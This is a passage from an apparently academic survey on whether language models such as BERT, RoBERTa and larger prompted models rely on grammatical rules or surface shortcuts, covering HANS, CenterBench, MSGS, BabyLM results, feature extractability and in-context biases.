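| Clause after "because" and clause after "unless" | 3% | 100% |
| Main clause after an "although" clause and after an "unless" clause | 97% | 17% |
| Clause after "remembered that" and clause after "said that" | 43% | 98% |
| Passives (withheld in separate runs) | 0% | 0% |

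In the first three rows, BERT did well on both versions, so it had learned something that carried over to new templates. In the fourth row, it answered "non-entailment" almost every time, so the 100% there doesn't indicate success.

BERT failed most clearly on the passives. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passives from the training data but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong. It seems to have replaced its old shortcut with one that fitted the new training data, namely that a passive premise means non-entailment. When they withheld the non-entailed passives instead, BERT labelled every one of them as entailed.

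McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentence pairs from another study, which swapped the two sides of comparisons like "The cat is not more nasty than the dog". HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Training with HANS-like pairs raised BERT's score on short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, so sentence length may have limited what BERT learned.

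### Augmenting the data with a single construction

BERT might have failed on HANS because it lacked the necessary grammar, or because it had the grammar but did not use it. Min and colleagues saw a way to distinguish these explanations. If BERT already represents the grammar, a few examples of one construction should be enough to make it use the grammar for others too. If BERT lacks the grammar, it will need many examples of each construction.

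Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair neutral. Because the swaps were automatic, many hypotheses are odd and some labels are wrong. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, the seller presumably met the buyer, so neutral is the wrong label. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT several times with each set.

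With the largest set, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The 28% baseline came from 100 training runs and was higher than the 16% in the original study. BERT got 53% of the subject-object swaps in HANS right with 101 pairs, and already got all of them right with 405.

Accuracy also improved on constructions that Min and colleagues had not added. It rose from 33% to 83% on pairs with relative clauses, from 41% to 89% on pairs with prepositional phrases, and from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". For these constructions, the results favour the explanation that BERT had learned the grammar but did not use it.

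Part of the gain could have come from a general reluctance to predict entailment, since the added pairs had complete word overlap and were labeled "neutral". Accuracy on the entailed pairs did fall. But this reluctance should also have helped with non-entailed passives, and BERT got only 13% of those right. Adding passive sentences to the training data helped even less with passives, where BERT scored 1%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's knowledge of passives may be weak.

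### Prompted and larger models

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten large language models on HANS by prompting. Each prompt contained eight solved examples from MNLI, followed by a HANS premise and a question such as "Is it definitely true that the lawyer advised the actor?" The paper used 100 pairs for each combination of heuristic and label. The table compares five of the models with McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT.

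| Model | Entailed pairs, average | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72% | 98% | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 94% | 48% | 49% |
| PaLM | 98% | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 78% | 36% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 99% | 78% | 27% |

These models mostly no longer labeled a hypothesis as entailed when it only reordered words from the premise, but many still did when the hypothesis appeared intact in the premise. The GPT-3.5 model did best on the non-entailed pairs, partly because it answered "no" more often, which lowered its score on the entailed pairs. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained further on human demonstrations, did worse than PaLM on the non-entailed pairs.

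Asking for an explanation before the answer lowered accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for eight of the ten models, from 64% to 58% for GPT-4 and from 82% to 2% for the oldest GPT-3 model. The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. Its sample explanations compare the grammatical roles of words in the two sentences. That comparison would give the wrong answer for "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", because "the senators" is the subject of "ran" in both.

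In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested larger models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on HANS and four other inference datasets. All the models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt, improved a lot with even one, and gained little after three or four. Larger models did better. The researchers found almost no HANS sentences in the training data of the two Llama-style models they checked, so memorisation is unlikely to explain those models' scores. But the main results are overall accuracies, which do not show whether the remaining errors follow a heuristic.

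Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two models from 2024 with a sentence of guidance before each training example. Llama 3.1 8B then got 98.9% of entailed HANS pairs right but only 42.3% of non-entailed pairs, and Qwen 2.5 7B got 99.5% and 43.4%. These scores are far better than BERT's, but both models still labeled most non-entailed pairs as entailed, which is the error the heuristics predict. Both are small by 2026 standards, so the scores may not carry over to the strongest models.

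### Structure against plausibility

HANS deliberately keeps its sentences plausible. CenterBench, a newer dataset by Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, varies plausibility to find out whether models use it in place of grammar. The sentences are centre-embedded, with each relative clause inside another:

- depth 1: The cat that the dog chased meowed.
- depth 2: The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed.

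At depth *n*, a sentence has *n* + 1 nouns followed by their *n* + 1 verbs in reverse order, so the last verb belongs to the first noun. Dogs often chase cats, so a model could answer "Who chased the cat?" without using the grammar. In the implausible sentences, each noun gets a verb that suits the next noun, and the last noun gets one that suits the first. This could produce "The doctor that the police officer that the lawyer prescribed medicine to cross-examined patrolled."

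CenterBench extends a 2019 test by Wilcox and colleagues, which had plausible and implausible sentences at only one depth. CenterBench has 30 of each at six depths, for a total of 360 sentences. There are six questions about each noun, or 9,720 in all, ranging from "What did the dog do?" to "What series of events led to the dog's action?"

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released between late 2024 and mid-2025, without reasoning. They then tested each model or its sister model with reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. Plausibility made little difference at the first two depths, but by depth 6 accuracy was over 9 percentage points higher on plausible sentences.

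The effect was much larger on simple questions about who did what. These are Claude's scores on them:

| Depth | No reasoning, plausible | No reasoning, implausible | Reasoning, plausible | Reasoning, implausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
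| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 99.5% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Reasoning reduced the gap between plausible and implausible sentences here from 38 points to 3 at depth 6. On the questions of medium difficulty, which ask Claude to count the participants or follow a chain of two verbs, plausibility made almost no difference without reasoning, but with reasoning Claude scored 13 points higher on plausible sentences at depth 6. The other two models gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

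Plausibility did not always help. When asked about the consequences of a participant's involvement, the models without reasoning were right 20.4% of the time on implausible sentences and 14.8% on plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues also give median gaps across depths and question types, and Claude's is the largest at 26.8 points. Claude's average gap across the same questions is about 8 points, so the median probably counts gaps in either direction and does not measure how much plausibility helped.

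The two kinds of sentence have the same structure but different words, so they are not matched pairs in the sense used for the comparative correlative. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, and a program assembled the others. "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted" has rarer verbs than "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced", and some of the gap may come from that. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. This is a fair point about combinations, but it does not address how rare the individual verbs are.

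The comparison with people is too small to support strong conclusions. Three people answered six questions about one sentence for each version and depth, up to depth 4. Their accuracy on plausible sentences went from 83% to 67%, 39% and then 72% as depth increased, which probably reflects the particular sentences and people.

The design would allow a more precise test, closer to HANS. A model that matched nouns and verbs by plausibility would say that the doctor in the sentence above prescribed medicine, when the doctor patrolled. Counting such answers would show how many errors come from plausibility. Madhusudan and colleagues found an example in Gemini's written reasoning, which paired "bicycle" with "cycled around" although the grammar required "orbited", but their main measure is the accuracy gap.

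*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) does compare answers with both rules, but for logical arguments rather than grammar. Its test items are syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, each labeled for whether the conclusion follows and whether it is believable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers matched logical validity 99.6% of the time and believability 51.7% of the time, about what one would expect if the model ignored believability. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 59.2% and 73.7%, so believability predicted its answers better than validity did.

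## Training data in which the construction and the shortcut agree

McCoy and colleagues wrote the test pairs for HANS, but they took most of the training pairs from MNLI, which contains a few hundred counterexamples to the overlap rule. A researcher who also writes the training sentences can leave out every counterexample, so that the construction and the shortcut predict all the training labels equally well. Testing the classifier on sentences for which the two rules give opposite labels therefore shows which rule it tends to learn.

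In the comparative correlative templates, the construction and the adjacency rule "positive if 'the' directly follows a comparative" happen to give the same labels to the training sentences. They also agree on the templated test sentences, so those sentences can't show which one a classifier learned. A disambiguating test set would include "The more she practiced, the better she became", which is a comparative correlative but has no "the" directly after a comparative, and "The judges gave the taller the prize", which has "the" directly after "taller" but isn't a comparative correlative.

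### Four grammatical features and five simpler ones

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set) dataset to measure such preferences. It combines four linguistic features with five surface features.

| Type | Question about the sentence | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linguistic | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
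| Linguistic | Does it have an adjective? | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Is it a control construction? | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Surface | Is the first word "the"? | The cat meowed. | A cat meowed. |
| Surface | Is it longer than a set number of words? | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
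| Surface | Does it contain "the"? | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Is it in title case? | The Cat Meowed. | The cat meowed. |

Of these, the control construction is the closest to the constructions discussed so far. In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", "likely" describes the possibility that Sue will sleep, not Sue herself. The two sentences have the same word order, so a classifier can distinguish them only if it has learned how "eager" and "likely" behave.

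Pairing each of the four linguistic features with each of the five surface features gives 20 ambiguous tasks, each with 50,000 sentences. Nine further tasks, with 30,000 sentences each, test one feature at a time. Warstadt and colleagues call these control tasks, but they have real labels, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which have random ones. The nine tasks show that a model can learn each feature on its own. Without them, a classifier that relied on the surface feature might have done so only because it could not learn the linguistic one. Warstadt and colleagues dropped a planned feature, whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites, because only the model trained on the most text could learn it on its own.

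### Eight sentences from one task

MSGS generates its ambiguous tasks in sets of eight sentences. The linguistic feature is present or absent, the surface feature is present or absent, and the sentence comes from a training template or a test template. This is one complete set from the task that pairs the form of the main verb with the word "the":

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Use |
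| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | Training |
| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | Training |
| These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no | Counterexample |
| These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes | Counterexample |
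| These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | Test |
| These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | Test |
| These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | yes | yes | Check on new templates |
| These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | no | no | Check on new templates |

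In the basic experiment, the classifier trains only on sentences like the first two. It can learn to answer "yes" when the main verb ends in "-ing" or when the sentence contains "the". Looking for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence would not help, because each of the eight sentences has exactly one verb in that form. The fifth and sixth sentences distinguish the two rules. The correct label always depends on the form of the main verb, so a classifier that relies on "the" gets both wrong.

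The main verb is also the last verb in the test sentences, whereas it is the first in the training sentences above. A classifier that had learned "the first verb ends in '-ing'" would therefore get the fifth and sixth sentences wrong too, and its test score would be the same as that of a classifier relying on "the". The last two sentences distinguish these classifiers because, of the two rules, only the one based on "the" labels them correctly. Warstadt and colleagues also used several templates for the training sentences in most tasks, so a rule that happens to fit one template may not fit the others.

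When a task depends on knowing particular words, such as which verbs are irregular, the training and test sentences also use separate word lists. MSGS therefore combines held-out vocabulary with held-out templates, unlike the comparative correlative dataset. MSGS sentences can be absurd ("The lawyer was sinking all canoes"), but plausibility is unrelated to any of the nine features.

### The linguistic bias score

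Warstadt and colleagues summarise a classifier's answers with the linguistic bias score. This is the Matthews correlation between its answers and the correct labels on the disambiguating test set:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A score of 1 means the classifier always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature.

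Suppose a classifier gives these answers to 200 test sentences:

| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 sentences with the linguistic feature only | 30 | 70 |
| 100 sentences with the surface feature only | 80 | 20 |

The numerator is 30 × 20 − 80 × 70 = −5,000. The denominator is √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90), or about 9,950, so the score is −0.50. The classifier got 50 of the 200 sentences right (25%), which on such a test means that it mostly followed the surface feature.

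A score of 0 is harder to interpret because the classifier may be guessing, mixing the two rules or using a third rule unrelated to either. An average near 0 over many tasks can also result from strong preferences in opposite directions. If every run ended at exactly 1 or −1, an average of 0.24 would mean that 62% of the runs followed the linguistic feature and 38% the surface feature.

### Learned early, preferred late

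Warstadt and colleagues used MSGS to test how these preferences change with the amount of text a language model trains on. They trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia and self-published books, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose training text they estimate at about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model 267 times, varying the task, learning rate and number of counterexamples, for a total of 3,471 runs.

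Most models, even those trained on little text, did almost perfectly on the control tasks. The exceptions were models trained on fewer than 100 million words, which did badly on the tasks for adjectives and the control construction. Warstadt and colleagues excluded ambiguous tasks when a model scored below 0.7 on the control task for either feature.

On the ambiguous tasks, by contrast, where the training data had no counterexamples, all the models trained on up to 1 billion words had an overall surface bias. Only RoBERTa-base used the linguistic features with some regularity, and it still relied on the surface feature much of the time. When the labels matched the presence of "the" perfectly, RoBERTa-base usually classified sentences by the grammatical feature instead, which none of the models trained on less data did. So these models could learn grammatical features from relatively little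 text, but needed far more before they relied on them over surface features.

The preferences also depended on which features competed. Most models classified by the linguistic feature when it competed with sentence length, but showed a strong preference for title case over any linguistic feature. Even the smaller models therefore cannot be described simply as preferring surface features.

The models differed in more than the amount of training text, however. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news, web pages and stories, so the jump in results between 1 billion and 30 billion words may partly reflect the kind of text. Only one model was trained on 30 billion words. The models trained on 1 million words were also smaller, with 45 million parameters instead of 125 million.

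### Adding a few counterexamples

Real training data usually contain some counterexamples to a shortcut. To imitate this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of about 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples (about 10, 30 or 100 sentences), a method called inoculation. The next table gives the share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to overtake the surface rule across the 20 tasks.

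| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | Incomplete change even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Change already under way at 0% |

Inoculation makes it possible to compare models that all choose the surface rule when the data are fully ambiguous. A model that needs 30 counterexamples to adopt the linguistic rule has a weaker surface bias than one that needs 100. In the task that pairs irregular verbs with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models trained on 1 million words eventually gave up the title-case rule in this task but never adopted the verb rule, so evidence against a shortcut does not guarantee that a classifier will find the intended rule.

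The counterexamples use the training templates and the test sentences use other templates, so a classifier can't pass by memorising the counterexamples. Min and colleagues used a similar share in their HANS experiment, where 405 swapped sentence pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI's training data, were enough to correct BERT on subject-object swaps.

### MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report the results of the competition's first round, which took place in 2023 and included MSGS. They also tested two models trained on far more text.

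| Model | Training text | Mean MSGS score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa-base | About 30 billion words | 0.24 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.29 |
| OPT-125M, baseline | 100 million words | 0.13 |
| OPT-125M, baseline | 10 million words | 0.10 |

The amount of text alone doesn't determine the preference. If it did, Llama 2 would have scored well above RoBERTa-base, and both would have beaten all the small-data models. ELC-BERT, which lets each layer combine the outputs of all the earlier ones, scored higher than Llama 2 with a tiny fraction of the text. Contextualizer, which scored higher still, changed the order of the training data by keeping samples from the same source together and shuffling the order of the sources in each pass. These are single systems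 that differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the table which change helped.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) revisit these results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, where they compare nine studies of small language models. Only the 2023 BabyLM results include MSGS; most of the other studies use minimal pairs. Bazin and colleagues note that MSGS does not really show whether a model has learned a particular construction, although a preference for grammatical rules might make learning more robust. They conclude that most BabyLM entries, including the winner in the 10-million-word category, favoured surface rules.

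That winner, ELC-BERT, had a mean score of 0.29. The two claims are compatible if the mean includes control tasks, on which most models score close to 1. For example, nine control tasks at 0.9 and twenty ambiguous tasks at −0.2 would average 0.14, even though the model preferred surface features. The positive baseline scores are a reason to suspect that control tasks raised the means, since the 2020 models trained on similar amounts of text had a clear surface bias. Scores for the ambiguous tasks alone would measure preference better.

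### Extractability and evidence

MSGS measures which rule a classifier prefers but doesn't explain why. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the preference depends on how easily the classifier can extract each feature from the language model and how much evidence in the training data separates the two features.

They call a feature *t* a target feature if the label can always be predicted from *t* alone. Any other feature is spurious, and the interesting spurious features are those that usually occur together with the target. In one of their tasks, *t* is "the subject agrees with the verb" and the spurious feature *s* is "the noun before the verb is singular". Sentences then fall into four groups. (The target-only example below is invented.)

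| | Noun before the verb is singular | Noun before the verb is plural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject agrees with verb | Both: The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | Target only: The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. |
| Subject doesn't agree | Spurious only: The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | Neither: The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. |

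Training starts with equal numbers of "both" and "neither" sentences, which are fully ambiguous. Lovering and colleagues then add spurious-only sentences and define the evidence against the shortcut as their share of the training set *D*:

evidence = |D_spurious-only| / |D|

This differs from inoculation in MSGS, where some counterexamples have only the linguistic feature and others have only the surface feature.

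For extractability, they use minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. A classifier trains on a small block of examples and predicts the labels in the next block. It then trains on both blocks and predicts a third, and so on. Each label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A label predicted with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one predicted with probability 0.9 costs about 0.15. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low total cost. The relative extractability of the target is

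MDL(s) / MDL(t)

so a higher ratio means an easier target. Lovering and colleagues describe this as probing, but they let the whole network change during the measurement, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the language model fixed.

They first tried the idea on lists of ten numbers, using a small neural network without pretraining. The spurious feature was always whether the list contained a 2.

| Target feature | MDL of the target, in thousands of bits | Relative extractability |
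| --- | --- | --- |
| The list contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers match | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers match | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers match | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the target was the presence of a 1, spurious-only examples made up 0.1% of the training data when the network first made no errors. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when much of the training data contradicted the shortcut. (There were 200,000 training lists, so sending the labels without any prediction would cost 200,000 bits. The last two features cost more than that because the network overfitted the small early blocks.)

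Lovering and colleagues then generated 20 English datasets from templates: seven on subject-verb agreement, four on words like "ever" that need a negative context, and nine on filler-gap dependencies. The shortcuts included sentence length, particular words, tense and whether nouns were singular. Each training set began with 2,000 sentences, and the share of spurious-only sentences ranged from 0% to 50%. For each dataset, they recorded the smallest share at which a model reached a near-perfect F-score, above 0.99.

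The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the less evidence the models needed. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. It was −0.58 for an older type of network using GloVe word vectors, which could learn only 11 of the 20 target features even in isolation. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned the target even from fully ambiguous data.

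Based on the squared correlations, relative extractability accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in ranks for BERT, but only about a quarter for GPT-2. With a closely related measure of extractability, the correlations for the four pretrained models stayed between −0.56 and −0.81, while the one for the older network disappeared.

We should expect some correlation because of how Lovering and colleagues measured the target's extractability. Target-only English sentences are often hard to generate, so they trained a classifier to distinguish "both" sentences from spurious-only ones, which is much the same distinction that fine-tuning with counterexamples requires. They acknowledge that their results don't establish that extractability causes the preference. A stronger test would be to make a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning and then check whether the model needs fewer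 counterexamples.

Still, the account can explain two puzzling results. A probe can find grammatical information in a model whose fine-tuned version ignores it, because another feature may be easier to extract. The MSGS models may have neglected sentence length because it is harder to extract than title case, although Warstadt and colleagues did not measure this. If "comparative before 'the'" is much easier to extract than the comparative correlative, the account predicts that a classifier will need many sentences like "The judges gave the taller the prize".

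### Grouping sentences by verb or by construction

Researchers can also compare a word with a construction without giving a classifier any labels. In an experiment by Bencini and Goldberg in 2000, 17 people sorted 16 sentences into four piles by overall meaning. The sentences combined four verbs with four constructions:

| Construction | Sentence with "threw" | Sentence with "sliced" |
| --- | --- | --- |
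| Transitive | Anita threw the hammer. | Barbara sliced the bread. |
| Ditransitive | Chris threw Linda the pencil. | Jennifer sliced Terry an apple. |
| Caused motion | Pat threw the keys onto the roof. | Meg sliced the ham onto the plate. |
| Resultative | Lyn threw the box apart. | Nancy sliced the tire open. |

In the original experiment, the piles of sentences were closer to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) adapted the experiment for language models in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*. They used templates to produce 1,000 sets of 16 sentences, and each set used four verbs from a list of ten. For each sentence, they averaged the token vectors from the model's second-to-last layer, then used a clustering program to divide the 16 averages into four groups. They counted how many sentences would have to move to produce a perfect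 sort by verb and how many to produce one by construction. The maximum for either count was 12.

The model trained on 1 million words grouped the sentences more by verb than by construction. Models trained on 10 million words or more grouped them more by construction, and this tendency grew with the amount of training text. An earlier study found a similar pattern in Chinese learners of English, with beginners sorting by verb and advanced learners by construction.

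The smaller models belong to the same family as those in the MSGS experiments, where even 1 billion words were not enough to overcome the surface bias. The two results don't conflict, because grouping the vectors needs no fine-tuning and the competing features are different. The verb is only one of a sentence's four or more words, so it may have little influence on the average of the sentence's vectors.

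The review *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* infers that the models must have recognised a shared pattern, because the sentences within a construction shared no vocabulary. But that pattern could be simple. Sentences with the same construction have similar lengths and the same order of word categories, such as a name right after the verb in the ditransitive, so a clustering program could group them by those properties alone. Crossing verbs with constructions rules out the verb as an explanation, but not these surface properties.

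In a second experiment, Li and colleagues filled construction templates with random real words to make sentences like "She traded her the epicenter." They compared RoBERTa's vector for each random verb with its average vectors for "gave", "made", "put" and "took", each close in meaning to one of the four constructions. For every construction, the matching verb was the closest. With the rarer verbs "handed", "turned", "placed" and "removed", the matching verb always ranked first or second. The vectors may have captured typical neighbouring words instead of meaning, since "give" appears in the ditransitive in an estimated 87% of its uses. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing whether a model infers that someone received something.

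### Ambiguous prompts and rewards

A prompt with a handful of solved examples is often an ambiguous training set, because so few examples seldom rule out every alternative. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, made the ambiguity complete. They gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples labelled 0 or 1, for which two features predicted the labels equally well. Then they asked for labels on 1,200 examples where the features disagreed. For a feature *h*, the measure is

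h-accuracy = number of answers that match h / number of test examples

The two features' accuracies add up to 100%, so 50% means no preference.

The models were davinci (the original GPT-3) and text-davinci-002 (a version trained further to follow instructions). Both classified reviews by sentiment far more often than by features such as length or the presence of the word "food". They differed on MNLI sentence pairs, for which the table gives the percentage of answers that followed the competing feature instead of entailment.

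| Feature competing with entailment | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Word overlap | 69.5 | 39.2 |
| Length of the hypothesis | 52.3 | 27.3 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | 41.9 | 34.7 |

Davinci therefore favoured word overlap when the examples fit both features, and text-davinci-002 favoured entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's further training may have included similar tasks. If so, its result may reflect familiarity with the task rather than a general preference for meaning over surface features.

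Unlike a classifier trained only on labels, a prompted model can also take instructions. Averaged over the tasks where the models didn't already have a near-perfect preference, describing the intended standard feature raised its accuracy by 12.2 points from 59.1% for text-davinci-002, but by only 1.6 points from 39.5% for davinci. Replacing half of the 16 examples with disambiguating ones raised it by 9.4 points for text-davinci-002 and 12.9 for davinci. Half is a much larger share of counterexamples than in MSGS, but eight examples is close to the ten that were enough for RoBERTa-base in one MSGS task.

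The models were hard to steer toward using word overlap. Instructions to use it lowered accuracy on that feature by 3.8 points for text-davinci-002 and 6.3 points for davinci. Meaningful label words didn't help either, and disambiguating examples helped only text-davinci-002, by 12.7 points. These experiments date from January 2023 and did not include a grammatical construction, so they show how to measure the preferences of prompted models but provide little evidence about current ones.

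In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for its output instead of a correct label, but the reward can be just as ambiguous. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when the prompt contained a target feature and negatively when it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

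As in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, target features that were easier to extract led to higher rewards on prompts where the target and spurious features disagreed. The easiest targets needed no counterexamples. For three progressively harder targets, GPT-2 earned high rewards on prompts containing only the spurious feature once counterexamples made up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data, respectively.

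More counterexamples improved results on target-only prompts in the film ratings task, but in most of the other tasks GPT-2 did not learn to follow the target when it appeared alone. It may have learned how to respond to each of the three kinds of training prompt without finding the rule behind them. In the hardest task, which depended on the number of spaces, a high share of counterexamples reduced the reward on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to always write negative continuations. They excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only runs in which training had at least partly worked.

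### When the sentence form is the shortcut

In MSGS, grammar is the intended rule and a simpler feature is the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues instead made grammar the shortcut by giving each kind of fact its own template, a sequence of parts of speech. The OLMo-2 models did well on familiar templates, even when antonyms reversed the meaning, but did much worse when a fact appeared in the template for another kind of fact.

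The training sentences did not name the relation between the two things in the fact. A sentence about a country might say that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" it. Shaib and colleagues chose this neutral wording to avoid giving away the kind of fact. But the model can then infer the intended answer only from the thing the sentence is about and the sentence's form. If one form always goes with countries and another with genres, a learner can reasonably treat the forms as small artificial constructions with those meanings, but doing so is scored as a mistake.

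The models did not rely on parts of speech alone, either. When Shaib and colleagues replaced words with random ones of the same category, accuracy on the familiar templates fell to between 13% and 24%. By the researchers' own criteria, a model that depends on a syntactic template should still do well on these sentences. The antonym sentences on which the models succeeded kept more of the original wording, so particular words probably helped. On paraphrases, which kept the meaning but changed the structure, accuracy was 53% for the smallest model and 84% for the largest.

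Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same problem in models they had not trained themselves, using instructions from an existing dataset. For each item, they called a template "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with it and "cross-domain" if it did not. They then changed the wording of both and compared the results. On a sentiment task, replacing words with synonyms gave these accuracies:

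| Model | In-domain templates | Cross-domain templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

A gap is likely even without a link between syntax and subject matter, because swapping in synonyms often doesn't change whether a prompt works. The artificial training data avoid this circularity because the researchers decided in advance which template went with which kind of fact. Shaib and colleagues also could not confirm that GPT-4o and Llama 4 had been trained on the dataset, and they did not test reasoning models.

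## From held-out words to natural sentences

When a classifier passes a test on new sentences, how far it has generalised depends on what is new about them. Researchers can rule out different shortcuts by putting new words in the slots, making the sentences longer, switching to another template or using natural sentences instead of generated ones.

| New in the test | Success rules out | Could still explain success |
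| --- | --- | --- |
| Fillers | Memorised words and word pairs | Adjacent word categories, or the template as a whole |
| Lengths | Rules tied to a fixed position or a typical length | Adjacent word categories that survive in longer sentences |
| Templates | Recognition of the training template | A cue that the old and new templates share |
| Natural sentences | Reliance on the uniformity of generated text | Words and topics that differ between the classes |

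A classifier that succeeds on natural sentences still needs the other tests, because natural text contains cues that templates remove, such as the lexical cues in Weissweiler and colleagues' web sentences.

### Words that are new only to the classifier

Held-out vocabulary works as intended when a classifier learns only from the training sentences. A pretrained language model, however, has already been trained on most English words in many contexts. The test list for the comparative correlative includes "harder", "faster" and "longer", and BERT's pretraining data almost certainly contains all three in real comparative correlatives. Holding these words out of the probe's training sentences therefore doesn't make them new to BERT.

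*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) compares this with a 1958 experiment in which Jean Berko introduced children to an imaginary "wug" and asked what two of them would be called. If Berko had used a slug instead, a child could have answered "slugs" from memory without knowing any rule for plurals.

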